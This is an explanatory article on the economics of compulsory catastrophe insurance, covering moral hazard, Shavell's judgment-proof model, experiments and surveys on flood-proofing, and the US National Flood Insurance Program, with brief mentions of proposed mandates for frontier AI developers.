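# Compulsory insurance for catastrophic technological risks, and whether it can work for advanced AI

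## What problem is compulsory catastrophe insurance meant to solve?

Compulsory catastrophe insurance is insurance that the law requires people or firms to carry against rare, very damaging events, such as floods, earthquakes and accidents at nuclear plants. Some mandates apply to the people who may suffer the loss, and others to the firms that may cause it. Mandates covering ordinary accidents are more familiar. Most American states require car owners to carry liability insurance, and many require employers to insure their workers against injury. Several scholars now propose a mandate for companies that train the most capable AI models. The reasons for a mandate depend on who bears the loss.

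### What an insurance policy does

An insurance policy exchanges a small, certain payment for protection against a large, uncertain loss. The policyholder pays a premium, usually every year, and the insurer covers the kinds of loss described in the contract. The policyholder pays the first part of a covered loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. If a family's house suffers $300,000 of damage under a policy with a $5,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, the insurer pays $250,000, and the family pays the $5,000 deductible and the remaining $45,000.

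Insurers can make this offer because they pool many risks. Suppose 10,000 houses each have a 1% yearly chance of a fire that does $300,000 of damage. The insurer expects about 100 fires a year, or $30m of claims, and if the fires are independent, the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. A premium of $3,000 per house, plus something for expenses and profit, covers the claims in nearly every year. Suppose instead that the houses all stand on one floodplain, with a 1% yearly chance of a flood that does $300,000 of damage to every house. The average loss is still $30m a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $3bn in a year with a flood. It therefore needs a great deal of spare capital or reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. A reinsurer with contracts on several continents can pool floods and earthquakes much as a local insurer pools house fires.

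Insurance also changes behaviour. A family with full fire cover has less reason to replace old wiring, a problem economists call moral hazard. A deductible limits it, since the family still loses something in a fire. Insurers also face adverse selection, which means that people at higher risk are more likely to buy cover. Suppose half the owners in a town face a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000, the other half face a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If everyone buys, a premium of $2,000 covers the average expected loss. But the safer owners expect to lose only $1,000 a year, so some of them drop out. The average risk among the remaining customers rises, the premium rises with it, and more of the safer owners leave.

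### A homeowner and a flood

Property insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, so it's not obvious why a government should force anyone to buy it. A homeowner without insurance seems to harm mainly herself.

Many owners are uninsured. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) reports that natural catastrophes caused $220bn of damage that year and insurers covered 49% of it, the highest share in the reinsurer's records. That share overstates how much is usually insured, because fires and storms in well-insured parts of the United States caused much of the year's loss. In emerging economies, 80–90% of losses remain uninsured, and several rich countries have little insurance against rare, severe events such as earthquakes. When flash floods struck Central Texas in July 2025, flood insurance take-up in the region was about 3%, according to Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe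 Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*.

Low take-up of insurance does not by itself justify making it compulsory. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, points out that people differ in how much risk they are willing to carry. He argues that if they understand the risk and still decline cover, forcing them to buy it is mere paternalism, and if they misunderstand the risk, the government should first try to inform them. He gives more weight to the costs that uninsured people impose on everyone else. His main example is a patient who cannot pay a large hospital bill, which society then has to pay. Floods create the same problem, because governments seldom refuse help to people who have lost their homes. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, describes a general form of this problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. He uses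 the term "charity hazard" for the distortion that arises when the prospect of a government bailout caps what someone stands to lose. For example, a household that counts on disaster aid has less reason to buy cover or build on higher ground.

A mandate makes such households pay towards their own rescue in advance. It also stops safer owners from leaving the pool. French legislators justified compulsory flood cover on this ground in 1982, arguing that flood was uninsurable unless cover was compulsory. But a mandate also creates a cross-subsidy. In the town above, a compulsory premium of $2,000 charges each safer owner $1,000 a year more than her risk warrants, and the excess subsidises a neighbour in greater danger. If insurers can tell the two groups apart and charge each according to its risk, the subsidy disappears, but the owners in greater danger may then struggle to pay the premium.

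### A plant and its neighbours

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder causes to others. The neighbours of a chemical plant do not choose its precautions and are not parties to its insurance contract. If the plant explodes and its owner cannot pay, they bear the loss. Many lawyers defend compulsory liability cover solely as a way of getting victims paid. Economists tend to find this reason less persuasive, partly because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites an estimate that victims in the United States received only 42% of what defendants paid out. He thinks the better justification is its effect on the injurer's behaviour.

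That argument goes back to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). An injurer is judgment-proof, in Shavell's broad sense, if he has too few assets to pay in full for the harm he may cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a potential liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. He therefore spends too little on safety. He may also take up activities he would avoid if he faced their full cost.

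The model behind this is short. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · *h*

Under strict liability, a rule that makes an injurer pay however careful he was, the injurer minimises

*x* + *p(x)* · min(*y*, *h*)

since nobody can collect more than *y* from him. Whenever *y* is smaller than *h*, he stops adding precautions too early, and the poorer he is the earlier he stops.

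A firm with $10bn in assets might own a plant that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm. A precaution costing $100m a year would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $1bn a year to $500m. Society would save $500m a year for an outlay of $100m. But the firm can lose only the $10bn it has, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss from $100m a year to $50m. The firm declines the precaution because it costs more than the firm would save.

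Nor will the firm buy insurance of its own accord. Cover for the full $100bn would cost $1bn a year even at a price equal to the expected claims, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave to its neighbours. A smaller policy is no better a bargain. With $30bn of cover the firm would still owe $70bn after an accident and would still lose everything it has. (Shavell does find that owners who dislike risk, and whose assets come near to the possible harm, may insure voluntarily.)

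Suppose the law requires $30bn of cover, and the insurer bases the premium on whether the precaution is in place. The premium is $300m a year without it and $150m with it. The $150m saving exceeds the precaution's cost, so the firm takes it. If the insurer cannot observe the precaution, it charges $300m either way. The precaution then saves the firm only about $50m on its own assets, so the firm again declines to take it.

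The same arithmetic works for other limits:

| Compulsory cover | Can the insurer observe the precaution? | Yearly fall in premium | Yearly fall in the firm's own expected loss | Does the firm spend $100m on the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $50m | No |
| $5bn | Yes | $25m | $50m | No |
| $30bn | Yes | $150m | about $50m | Yes |
| $30bn | No | $0 | about $50m | No |
| $100bn | Yes | $500m | $0 | Yes |
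| $100bn | No | $0 | $0 | No |

So a mandate makes this firm safer only if the policy limit is large and the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. Halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth $100m to the firm and its insurer only if the cover and the firm's own assets total about $20bn, so a $5bn policy would not make this firm safer.

The last row, full cover at a fixed price, is worse than no mandate. An uninsured firm would buy the precaution if it cost $40m, because it would stand to save $50m. A firm with full cover at a fixed price has no losses to avoid, so in Shavell's model it takes no care. Partial cover does less harm, though paying the premium slightly weakens the firm's incentive to take care. A firm that has paid a $300m premium has only $9.7bn left to lose, so the precaution saves it $48.5m instead of $50m.

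Even a high insurance limit leaves any harm above it uncovered. Suppose a firm has $30bn of cover and $10bn of assets, and another precaution would cut the harm from an accident from $100bn to $50bn without making the accident less likely. Neither the insurer nor the firm would save money by it, because both would pay out in full either way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes this point about AI developers, who have no financial reason to care about further harm once damages exceed their assets and cover. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

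All of these figures also assume that a court would make the firm pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance cannot correct incentives without liability behind it, even where a statute requires firms to buy it. If gaps in the law or weak enforcement let companies escape paying for harm they cause, premiums no longer reflect the risk. In the example, if victims could enforce only two claims in five, the $30bn policy would cost $120m without the precaution and $60m with it. Including the $20m fall in the firm's own expected loss, the precaution would save the firm $80m, which is not enough for the firm to take it.

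Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm pays only if it took less care than the law demands. By adopting the precaution, the firm would escape liability altogether and save its whole expected loss of $100m a year, which just equals the precaution's cost. But a negligence rule requires a court to know which precautions the firm should have taken, and that is hard for a new technology.

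A mandate can discourage risky activity even when the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes. The firm in the example imposes $1bn of expected harm a year and, uninsured, bears $100m of it. With $30bn of compulsory cover it bears nearly $400m, and if the plant earns less than that, the firm will close it or never build it. Shavell distinguishes this effect on the level of activity from the effect on care, and only the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe.

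He suggests that when insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. A firm with $30bn of its own at stake would save $150m by adopting the precaution and would need no insurer to check on it. But such a rule shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for a single bad accident. Regulating safety directly is another alternative, as is making parent companies and lenders liable.

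The evidence on existing mandates is mixed. Faure cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia which found that compulsory car insurance in the United States made drivers less careful and increased traffic deaths. This may be because car insurers have traditionally known little about how their customers drive, though the finding does not prove that explanation. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental liability that firms with few assets take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance can help. The difference is probably due in large part to how much insurers can learn about their customers and what conditions they attach to the cover.

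### What makes a risk insurable

A law can oblige firms to buy insurance, but somebody has to be willing to sell it. Insurers usually look for four features in a risk:

- There are many exposures, and a loss at one does not make a loss at the others more likely.
- A loss is definite, so that both sides can establish when it happened, what caused it and how much it cost.
- The insurer can calculate the chance of a loss, from records or by some other means.
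- The premium is high enough to cover the expected claims and the cost of capital, and still low enough that buyers can afford it.

House fires have all four features. Floods lack independence, as in the example of the 10,000 houses on one floodplain, and the capital an insurer must hold against a bad year raises the premium. A severe accident at a hazardous plant is harder still to insure. There are few such plants and even fewer accidents from which to estimate the probability, and if the harm is illness that appears years later, the size of the loss can be disputed too. Risks have these features to varying degrees, and reinsurers cover many that don't fully meet all four.

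Compulsory insurance enlarges the pool of policyholders and keeps the safer ones in it, but it does not make the chance of a loss calculable. Faure finds it strange to respond to a shortage of cover by forcing everyone to buy it, when the shortage may reflect how hard the risk is to insure. He also warns that a government that makes insurance a condition of doing business becomes dependent on insurers. Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 required cover for installations that could do significant damage, but the requirement seems to have run into trouble because insurers were reluctant to provide it. The US Oil Pollution Act of the same year also required firms to prove they could pay, and new financial products emerged to meet the demand. Faure attributes the difference to stronger competition among American insurers.

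He would not solve the problem by forcing insurers to accept every applicant, because refusing careless firms is one of their main defences against moral hazard. But where cover is compulsory, an insurer can close a plant by refusing to cover it, and so in effect licenses the industry.

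## How does tying cover to risk reduction change what policyholders do?

The firm in the earlier example bought a precaution once its insurer could see it and lower the premium. A lower premium is only one of the conditions an insurer can attach to cover, and each condition requires the insurer to know something different. Take a backflow valve, a cheap fitting that stops floodwater from rising through a house's drains:

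| Condition | What the insurer does | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Sells no policy until the owner fits the valve | Whether the valve is there before the policy starts |
| Warranty | Sells the policy, but owes nothing if the valve turns out to be missing after a flood | Whether the valve was there, at the houses that claim |
| Premium discount | Charges less for each year the valve is in place | Whether the valve is there each year, and how far it lowers expected claims |
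| Higher deductible | Leaves the owner to pay more of any loss | Only the damage |
| Inspection | Sends an engineer, who recommends the valve or makes cover depend on it | The state of the house at each visit, and whether the owner followed the advice |
| Loan | Lends the owner the price of the valve, or finds a bank that will | Whether the owner spent the money on the valve |

An insurer puts the most pressure on an owner by refusing to cover her until she meets its conditions. A mandate increases that pressure by making it illegal for her to go without cover.

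A warranty is cheaper to enforce because the insurer has to check only the houses that flood. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% yearly chance of flooding, that is about 100 checks a year. Some German insurers write warranties for backflow valves into their flood policies (Hanger, Linnerooth-Bayer and colleagues, 2017, *Insurance, Public Assistance, and Household Flood Risk Reduction*). But an owner who never read the clause and has no valve discovers only after a flood that she has no cover. In liability insurance, a voided policy may leave the victims unpaid, which defeats one purpose of making the cover compulsory.

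A discount requires the insurer to know more than a warranty does, because it has to estimate how much the valve reduces losses as well as confirm that it exists. With a deductible, the insurer doesn't need to know about the valve, but the owner often has little reason to act. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $100,000 of damage. For $4,000 the owner can raise the boiler and wiring and lay water-resistant floors, which would cut the damage by 40% and the expected loss by $400 a year. But with a $5,000 deductible, she pays $5,000 after a flood whether the damage is $100,000 or $60,000, so the insurer gets the whole $400 saving. The deductible would have to exceed $60,000 before she gained anything. A deductible of 20% of the damage gives her slightly more reason to act, because her share of a loss would fall from $20,000 to $12,000, which is worth $80 a year to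 her.

### Smaller losses and rarer losses

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability. Water-resistant floors are self-insurance, while a sounder pressure vessel at a chemical plant is self-protection. Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance*, summarise the main result of Ehrlich and Becker's model as being that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can complement self-protection.

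Cover and self-insurance are substitutes because they do the same job. Each costs money now and leaves the owner better off after a flood, so she should buy whichever does so more cheaply. Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette (2023), in *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?*, give the condition in a form that is easy to apply. Let *e* be spending on the measure, *S(e)* the reduction in the loss that it brings, and *π* the price of a dollar of cover. The owner should keep spending until

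*S′(e)* = 1/*π*

A homeowner who can buy both insurance and precautions does best to spend on precautions until the last dollar reduces the loss by as much as a dollar of premium would buy in cover. Suppose a $4,000 measure reduces the possible damage to her house by $40,000. Spread over 20 years at 5% interest, it costs about $320 a year, so each dollar of annual cost reduces the damage by $125. At a premium of one cent per dollar of cover, a dollar buys only $100 of cover, so the measure is the better purchase. If a government subsidises the premium down to half a cent, a dollar buys $200 of cover, and she does better to insure and leave the house as it is. This assumes that her premium falls when the possible damage does. If she must buy the same policy at the same price either way, the measure saves her no premium.

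By contrast, insurance can encourage self-protection, which means spending money to make a loss less likely. An uninsured owner who spends money to prevent a flood is even poorer if the flood comes anyway. An insured owner whose premium follows the probability gets a guaranteed saving every year. With $100,000 of cover at a price equal to the expected claims, halving a 1% chance of a flood saves her $500 a year. As with the firm's precaution, this works only if the insurer can observe what she has done. Ehrlich and Becker warned, in a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, that insurance would usually discourage self-protection if the insurer could not observe it.

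A homeowner cannot prevent a flood or an earthquake, so most of what she can do is self-insurance, which means reducing the damage if one happens. The owner of a hazardous plant can often reduce the chance of an accident as well as the damage it would cause.

### Why an owner may refuse a measure that pays for itself

Suppose now that the insurer can see the $4,000 measure and offers the full $400 a year as a discount. Over 25 years, at a 5% discount rate, the savings are worth about $5,600 today, so the owner should accept if she counts all of them. If she looks only five years ahead, she sees savings worth about $1,700 and declines. She would have to look about 15 years ahead for the savings to cover the cost. She is right to decline if she expects to move in five years and doubts that a buyer will pay more for a flood-proofed house.

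Howard Kunreuther, an economist at the Wharton School, argued for addressing this with long insurance contracts and loans for risk-reduction measures. Mol and colleagues cite his 2011 work with Erwann Michel-Kerjan for the idea that a loan helps people who give much more weight to the immediate cost than to the later benefit. A 20-year loan of $4,000 at 5% costs about $320 a year. With a $400 premium discount, the owner is about $80 better off in the first year, so she doesn't need to look far ahead to see that the measure pays.

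The result depends on the terms of the loan. Repayments would be about $520 a year over ten years at 5%, and about $407 a year over 20 years at 8%. Both are more than she would save, so the lender must offer a long loan at a low rate.

The discount also has to last as long as the loan. With an ordinary one-year policy, the insurer can raise the premium or withdraw from the area in the fourth year, leaving the owner with 17 years of repayments and no discount. Kunreuther proposed policies that run for many years and stay with the house when it changes hands. A longer policy also gives the insurer more reason to check the work. An inspection costing $300 uses up three-quarters of the first year's reduction in expected claims, but over 20 years it comes to about $24 a year. But an insurer that fixes its price for 20 years bears the risk that floods become more frequent. It will charge for that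 risk or insist on a right to revise the premium, which would make the discount less certain for the owner.

### Experiments

Market data make it hard to tell whether compulsory cover makes people careless, because a mandate leaves few uninsured people for comparison. Experiments can create that comparison group, as Mol and colleagues did in 2017 with 357 participants, mostly students, in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. Each player earned money in a simple task, bought a virtual house and kept 75,000 units in savings. The house then faced a 3% or 15% chance of flooding in each of 12 rounds, and a flood did 50,000 units of damage to an unprotected house. Players could pay for flood-proofing, which lasted for the remaining rounds.

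The software divided them at random into five groups. One had no insurance. The other four had compulsory cover at a price equal to the expected claims, with a deductible of 5%, 15% or 20% of the damage. Of these, one group had the cover alone, another also got a premium discount equal to the expected saving, a third could borrow the cost of flood-proofing at 1% interest, and the last had both the discount and the loan. With a 15% deductible, average spending on flood-proofing in the first round was as follows:

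| Group | 3% flood chance | 15% flood chance |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 2,712 | 7,288 |
| Compulsory cover | 2,405 | 4,050 |
| Cover and discount | 3,283 | 8,417 |
| Cover and loan | 1,750 | 3,050 |
| Cover, discount and loan | 3,421 | 7,807 |

When floods were frequent, cover reduced spending on precautions by 44%, a clear case of moral hazard. When they were rare, the fall was 11%, which could easily be chance. But the result for rare floods depended on the deductible. With a deductible of only 5%, insured players spent about a third less than uninsured ones even at the 3% probability, and across all 12 rounds that gap was statistically significant. One likely reason the effect was small elsewhere is that uninsured players spent so little on rare floods that there was little for cover to reduce. The groups were also small, at about 60 uninsured players and 120 with basic cover, and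 spending varied widely within each, so a fall of a quarter could have gone undetected in the first round.

The discount raised spending at both probabilities and every deductible, and roughly doubled it at the higher probability. Players with a discount spent more on average than players with no insurance, who bore the whole loss. The discount may have been more attractive because players received it every round, whereas flood-proofing an uninsured house paid off only if the house flooded. Higher deductibles had a smaller effect than the discount.

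The loan had no detectable effect, alone or on top of the discount. Mol and colleagues suggest that students may dislike borrowing, or may have objected to the 1% interest. They also point out that players repaid the loan over rounds lasting seconds or minutes. Kunreuther's loans are meant to help people who care too little about the distant future, so a game that ends within half an hour does little to settle whether the loans would work.

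Students are also unlike the people who buy flood insurance. *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) reports a second experiment, which used a simpler version of the game with 2,111 Dutch homeowners in the river delta, whose average age was 54. Each made one decision for a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding over 25 years. Some had no access to insurance, some had compulsory cover with a 5% deductible, and others could choose whether to buy. Some homeowners in the compulsory and voluntary schemes could also earn a discount by flood-proofing.

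Homeowners without access to insurance spent an average of 5,100 units on reducing risk, and those with compulsory cover spent 4,743, a difference that was not statistically significant. A discount raised average spending under compulsory cover to 5,858. Among homeowners who chose to insure, average spending was 4,478 without a discount and 6,321 with one.

The absence of moral hazard here is weaker evidence than it looks. A homeowner with compulsory cover could lose at most 2,500 units to a flood, because the deductible was 5% of 50,000. Yet those without a discount spent 4,743 on average to reduce that loss, which makes no financial sense however cautious they were. Some presumably misunderstood the game, or answered as they thought a responsible owner should. Mistakes also cost players very little. Everyone received about €1 for taking part, and the experimenters paid only one person,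 chosen at random, according to the result. Spending 5,000 units cost that person €50 and everyone else nothing, an average of about two cents per player. The discount result is more convincing, since spending moved in the predicted direction under both schemes, but the size of the effect may not be the same for a real bill of several thousand euros.

In the Amsterdam game, the stakes were larger but still low. A flood that destroyed 50,000 units cost an uninsured student €2.50 at the usual exchange rate. One participant, again chosen at random, played for a hundred times as much.

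Corcos and colleagues tested whether compulsory cover affects risk-averse people and risk-lovers differently. They gave 150 people in Montreal a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units, worth ten Canadian dollars, in each round. In nine rounds, participants had to hold a policy that paid 300, 500 or 700 units after a loss. In three others, they chose their own cover. In every round they could also pay for precautions that reduced the loss. Corcos and colleagues classed the 37 people who never bought cover voluntarily as risk-lovers and 93 others as risk-averse, and set aside 20 whose choices were inconsistent.

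Risk-averse people cut back on precautions as compulsory cover increased, so each extra 100 units of cover raised their total protection by only about 49. They responded more strongly when the compulsory policy gave them less cover than they had chosen for themselves, making up about 70% of the shortfall with precautions. When it gave them more, they cut precautions by only about a quarter of the excess.

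The risk-lovers took more precautions when cover was compulsory than when they could go without it, protecting about 64 more units on average. The theory behind the experiment predicts this. A risk-lover values an extra dollar more the richer he is, so a payout that leaves him less poor after a loss also makes further protection worth more to him. If the result holds outside the laboratory, it gives a mandate an advantage over voluntary insurance, because only a mandate reaches people who would never buy cover.

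In a preliminary version of their paper, Corcos and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high level of compulsory insurance increases prevention. That seems too favourable a conclusion for the risk-averse majority, who offset about half of each increase in cover by cutting prevention. Their game also pays a fixed sum after a loss, however small the remaining damage, so players who take precautions normally keep the benefit. Under a policy that pays for repairs, most of that benefit goes to the insurer, so compulsory cover could displace more prevention.

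Moral hazard does appear in at least one experiment with real losses. In *Information Asymmetries in Crop Insurance*, Gunnsteinsson (2016) allocated insurance at random among farmers in the Philippines and found that it made them less careful. He also found that farmers chose cover partly because they expected to take less care once they had it. Crop failures are common compared with severe floods, so his result is consistent with the Amsterdam finding that moral hazard grows with the probability of a loss. Farmers may also have taken less care because protecting crops takes effort every day, whereas a waterproof floor takes none once it is laid.

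### Household surveys

Surveys of real households avoid the problem of small stakes. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) applied four statistical models to data from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. The German data covered about 2,000 households along the Elbe and Danube after floods in 2002, 2005 and 2006. The American data came from telephone interviews with 1,698 coastal residents as three hurricanes approached, some only hours before landfall.

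Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017) reports a similar pattern in a separate survey of more than 1,000 New York homeowners, conducted about six months after Hurricane Sandy. Of those with flood insurance, 42% had taken long-term measures such as raising electrical equipment, compared with 30% of those without. Insured and uninsured owners made similar emergency preparations. Deductibles made little difference to what people did, perhaps because 62% of Americans with homeowners insurance in the surveys did not know how large their deductible was.

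This evidence does not establish that insurance makes people more careful, because a cautious person may both buy a policy and raise her boiler above flood level. Among homeowners in the Dutch experiment who were free to choose, those who bought cover spent 31% more on flood-proofing than those who declined it. Among those whom the software assigned to compulsory cover or no cover, the insured spent 7% less. A survey of the first group alone would have suggested that insurance encourages precaution, although much of the difference came from who chose to buy it.

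The New York data partly weaken this objection, since 44% of the respondents had bought flood insurance because they were required to, and they too were more likely than the uninsured to have taken long-term measures. But people who are required to insure may differ from the uninsured in other ways, because the American requirement applies mainly to mortgaged houses in mapped flood zones, where the danger is greater and building rules are stricter.

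Selection can also run the other way if owners of badly protected houses are keener to insure, and a simple comparison will then make insurance look worse for precaution than it is. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* reports that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk American flood zones buy flood insurance, even though premiums are only two-thirds of their expected costs, and that observable differences between homeowners help to explain who buys. Following the same households over time helps because researchers can see what changes. Hudson and Berghäuser (2023) did this in Germany in *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data*, and again found no general sign of moral hazard. Even so, a household that becomes more worried about floods may buy insurance and protect its house in the same year.

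These surveys mostly compare insured households with uninsured ones. Hanger and colleagues also asked about the conditions attached to the insurance. They interviewed 1,849 people by telephone in flood-prone parts of Austria, England and Romania in 2015. After allowing for country, past flood damage and several other factors, insured households were 6 percentage points more likely to have made structural changes to their homes, such as installing pumps or waterproof windows. They were 9 points more likely to have taken cheaper steps, such as making an emergency plan or storing sandbags.

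Among the insured, structural changes were more common in households that reported a warranty, a premium discount or advice from the insurer. Knowing about a deductible made no difference to structural changes but had a small positive association with the cheaper steps. This fits the calculation for the house with the $5,000 deductible. The link between structural changes and discounts or warranties is partly automatic, because a household that gets a discount for a pump must already own one.

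Few households had such conditions. Between half and about 70% of insured respondents in each country knew of a deductible, but only a few per cent mentioned a discount or a warranty. The exception was Romania, where more than 10% had to meet a risk-reduction condition before they could buy a policy. The surveys therefore mainly show how people behave under ordinary insurance and offer little evidence about conditional cover.

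The sample is also biased. In Austria the interviewers made 44 contact attempts for every completed interview, the median respondent was 57, and the survey excluded people who thought they faced no flood risk. The statistical model explained little of the variation between households.

Hanger and colleagues also looked for the "charity hazard" that Trout describes. Austria pays part of its residents' flood losses from a public fund, yet Austrians were about 20 percentage points more likely than the English or Romanians to have made structural changes. Many Austrians build their own houses, which makes such changes easier, so the comparison cannot rule out charity hazard. But people who felt safe behind public flood defences were 8 percentage points less likely to have taken the cheaper steps.

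Among households that had taken no measures, about half cited a low risk of flooding and 15% cited the cost. In Romania, more than 70% said the measures were too expensive. A discount spread over 25 years does not help a household that cannot pay for the measures now, unless it can also get a loan.

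## What have flood insurance schemes required, and have losses fallen?

Few of the insured households in the European surveys had conditions in their own policies. The United States instead attaches its main conditions to towns, through the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. People can buy the programme's cover only if their local government regulates building on the floodplain. Standard American homeowners policies exclude floods, so residents of towns that don't take part have few alternatives. In May 2026 the programme had 4.55 million policies and private companies had about 643,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026).

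### What the American programme requires

Communities can choose whether to join the US National Flood Insurance Program, and about 22,000 have joined. A member community adopts FEMA's map of the land that has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. A 1% annual chance amounts to about a 26% chance of a flood over a 30-year mortgage. Any new house in the mapped zone must have its lowest floor at or above the height that a 1% flood would reach. An older house is exempt until it needs repairs costing at least half its market value, at which point the owner must bring it up to the same standard.

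The programme's other condition applies to borrowers. Few people bought the cover when it was voluntary, so in 1973 Congress made it compulsory for anyone with a mortgage on a building in a mapped flood zone, if the lender is federally regulated or a federal agency backs the loan. The borrower must insure for the loan balance or the programme's $250,000 limit for damage to a house, whichever is less. The mandate therefore protects the lender first, and an owner who has nearly paid off her mortgage can comply with a policy that would cover only a small part of the cost of rebuilding.

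Communities can also earn discounts for their residents by doing more than the minimum. Under the Community Rating System, which FEMA set up in 1990, a local government collects points for measures such as stricter building codes, better maps, flood warnings and buying out houses on the floodplain. The points place it in a class from 10 to 1, and each step up from Class 10 takes another 5% off premiums, to a maximum of 45%. *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*, Horn's 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that 1,504 communities took part in October 2025, two of them in Class 1. They made up only 6.6% of the communities in the flood insurance programme but accounted for more than 72% of its policies.

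The discount goes to policyholders, although the council pays for most of the measures. In a town with 10,000 policies at $1,000 each, moving up one class saves residents $500,000 a year, and the council gains nothing except perhaps support from voters.

The price of a policy used to depend mainly on the flood zone and a few features of the building. A house in Rhode Island could cost as much to insure as a similar house in the same kind of zone in Florida, where floods are much more likely. Between 2021 and April 2023, FEMA replaced this method with Risk Rating 2.0, which uses catastrophe models to estimate the risk to each property. Premiums now reflect a house's elevation, distance from water and rebuilding cost.

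### Have the building rules reduced damage?

FEMA estimates that the programme's building standards avoid almost $2.4bn of flood losses a year, according to Horn. Any such figure depends on a guess about what people would have built without the rules.

*The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) estimated how flood-zone rules affected construction in Florida. It compared land just inside the boundaries of regulated flood zones with land just outside, where the danger is similar but the rules don't apply, and compared construction before and after the rules took effect. The rules reduced building in high-risk areas and increased the share of new houses built above flood level. In a post for LSE, Ostriker and Russo put the reduction in new floodplain development at almost a fifth over 40 years.

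Ostriker and Russo then put these effects into a model of where people choose to live, and concluded that the policy cuts expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction comes from building in safer places and three-quarters from raising houses. This is the best evidence that the American conditions have made buildings safer, but the 60% is a modelled figure, not a fall in recorded claims. It also doesn't separate the effect of the building code from that of the purchase mandate, because both begin at the same boundary.

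Simply comparing older and newer houses would be less reliable, because some places already had strict rules before they joined the programme. Lee County in Florida joined in 1984, but it already required houses in its most exposed coastal zone to stand at least 12 feet above mean sea level, according to the Cato Institute's *Do Coastal Building Codes Make Stronger Houses*. Comparing houses built there before and after 1984 would measure only the difference between two codes.

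### Do the discounts reduce it further?

Estimates for the Community Rating System vary widely. In *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation*, Gourevitch and Pinter (2023) analysed nationwide claims from 1998 to 2020 and found that communities with higher ratings had lower claims, roughly in proportion to their premium discounts. Their preliminary analysis (Gourevitch and Pinter, 2022) estimated that claims were 18% lower in Class 7 communities, which receive a 15% discount, than in communities outside the system.

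They also cite two earlier studies. Highfield and Brody (2017) found a reduction of more than 40%. Frimpong and colleagues (2020) studied only Alabama and Mississippi and found a reduction of about 6% in Class 5 communities and none in Classes 6 to 9.

The main difficulty in all this work is that communities choose whether to take part. Those that do are larger, richer and better educated on average. Many also act because they have just been under water. Liao, Sølvsten and Whitlock (2024), in *Community Responses to Flooding in Risk Mitigation Actions*, found that communities joined more often and did more after a flood, and that the effect was still growing up to ten years later. After a flood, the communities with the most money and administrative capacity gained three times as many points as those with the least, according to Resources for the Future's *After Floods, Communities Invest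 in Resilience Measures. But Is It Enough?*

A rich town may enforce its building code well whether or not FEMA awards points for it, which would make the rating system look more effective than it is. A town that joined just after an exceptional flood would have the same effect, since its next few years would probably be quieter anyway. Other biases make the system look less effective than it is. Towns in greater danger have more reason to join, and some of the points are for persuading residents to buy insurance, which raises claims even if the amount of damage stays the same.

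Cano Pecharroman (2023), in *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses*, compared how losses changed over time in communities that joined and in matched communities that did not. This method removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as being near a river or having a long-standing habit of enforcing codes. She found only mixed evidence that joining reduces losses. This is a good reason to doubt the 40% estimate, but joining may still have a smaller effect, or one limited to the communities that do the most.

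The measures a community takes seem to matter more than whether it joins. In Gourevitch and Pinter's published results, measures that physically reduce damage, such as buying out, raising or flood-proofing buildings, were associated with 20–30% lower claims. Many other activities that earn councils points had no visible effect in the preliminary analysis. Scientific American's *Cities 'Game' Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk* criticises the system for doing little to encourage adaptation to rising seas.

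Gourevitch and Pinter estimate that the rating system avoided $11.4bn of damage between 1998 and 2020, while policyholders received $12.1bn in discounts. They call this close match an endorsement of the system. If their estimate of the avoided damage is correct, the match does suggest that FEMA set the discounts at about the right level. But it does not show whether the measures were worth their cost. FEMA recovers the discounts through higher premiums in other communities, so they only move money between policyholders. The real cost is what councils and owners spent on the measures, which the estimate leaves out, along with the benefit to uninsured buildings.

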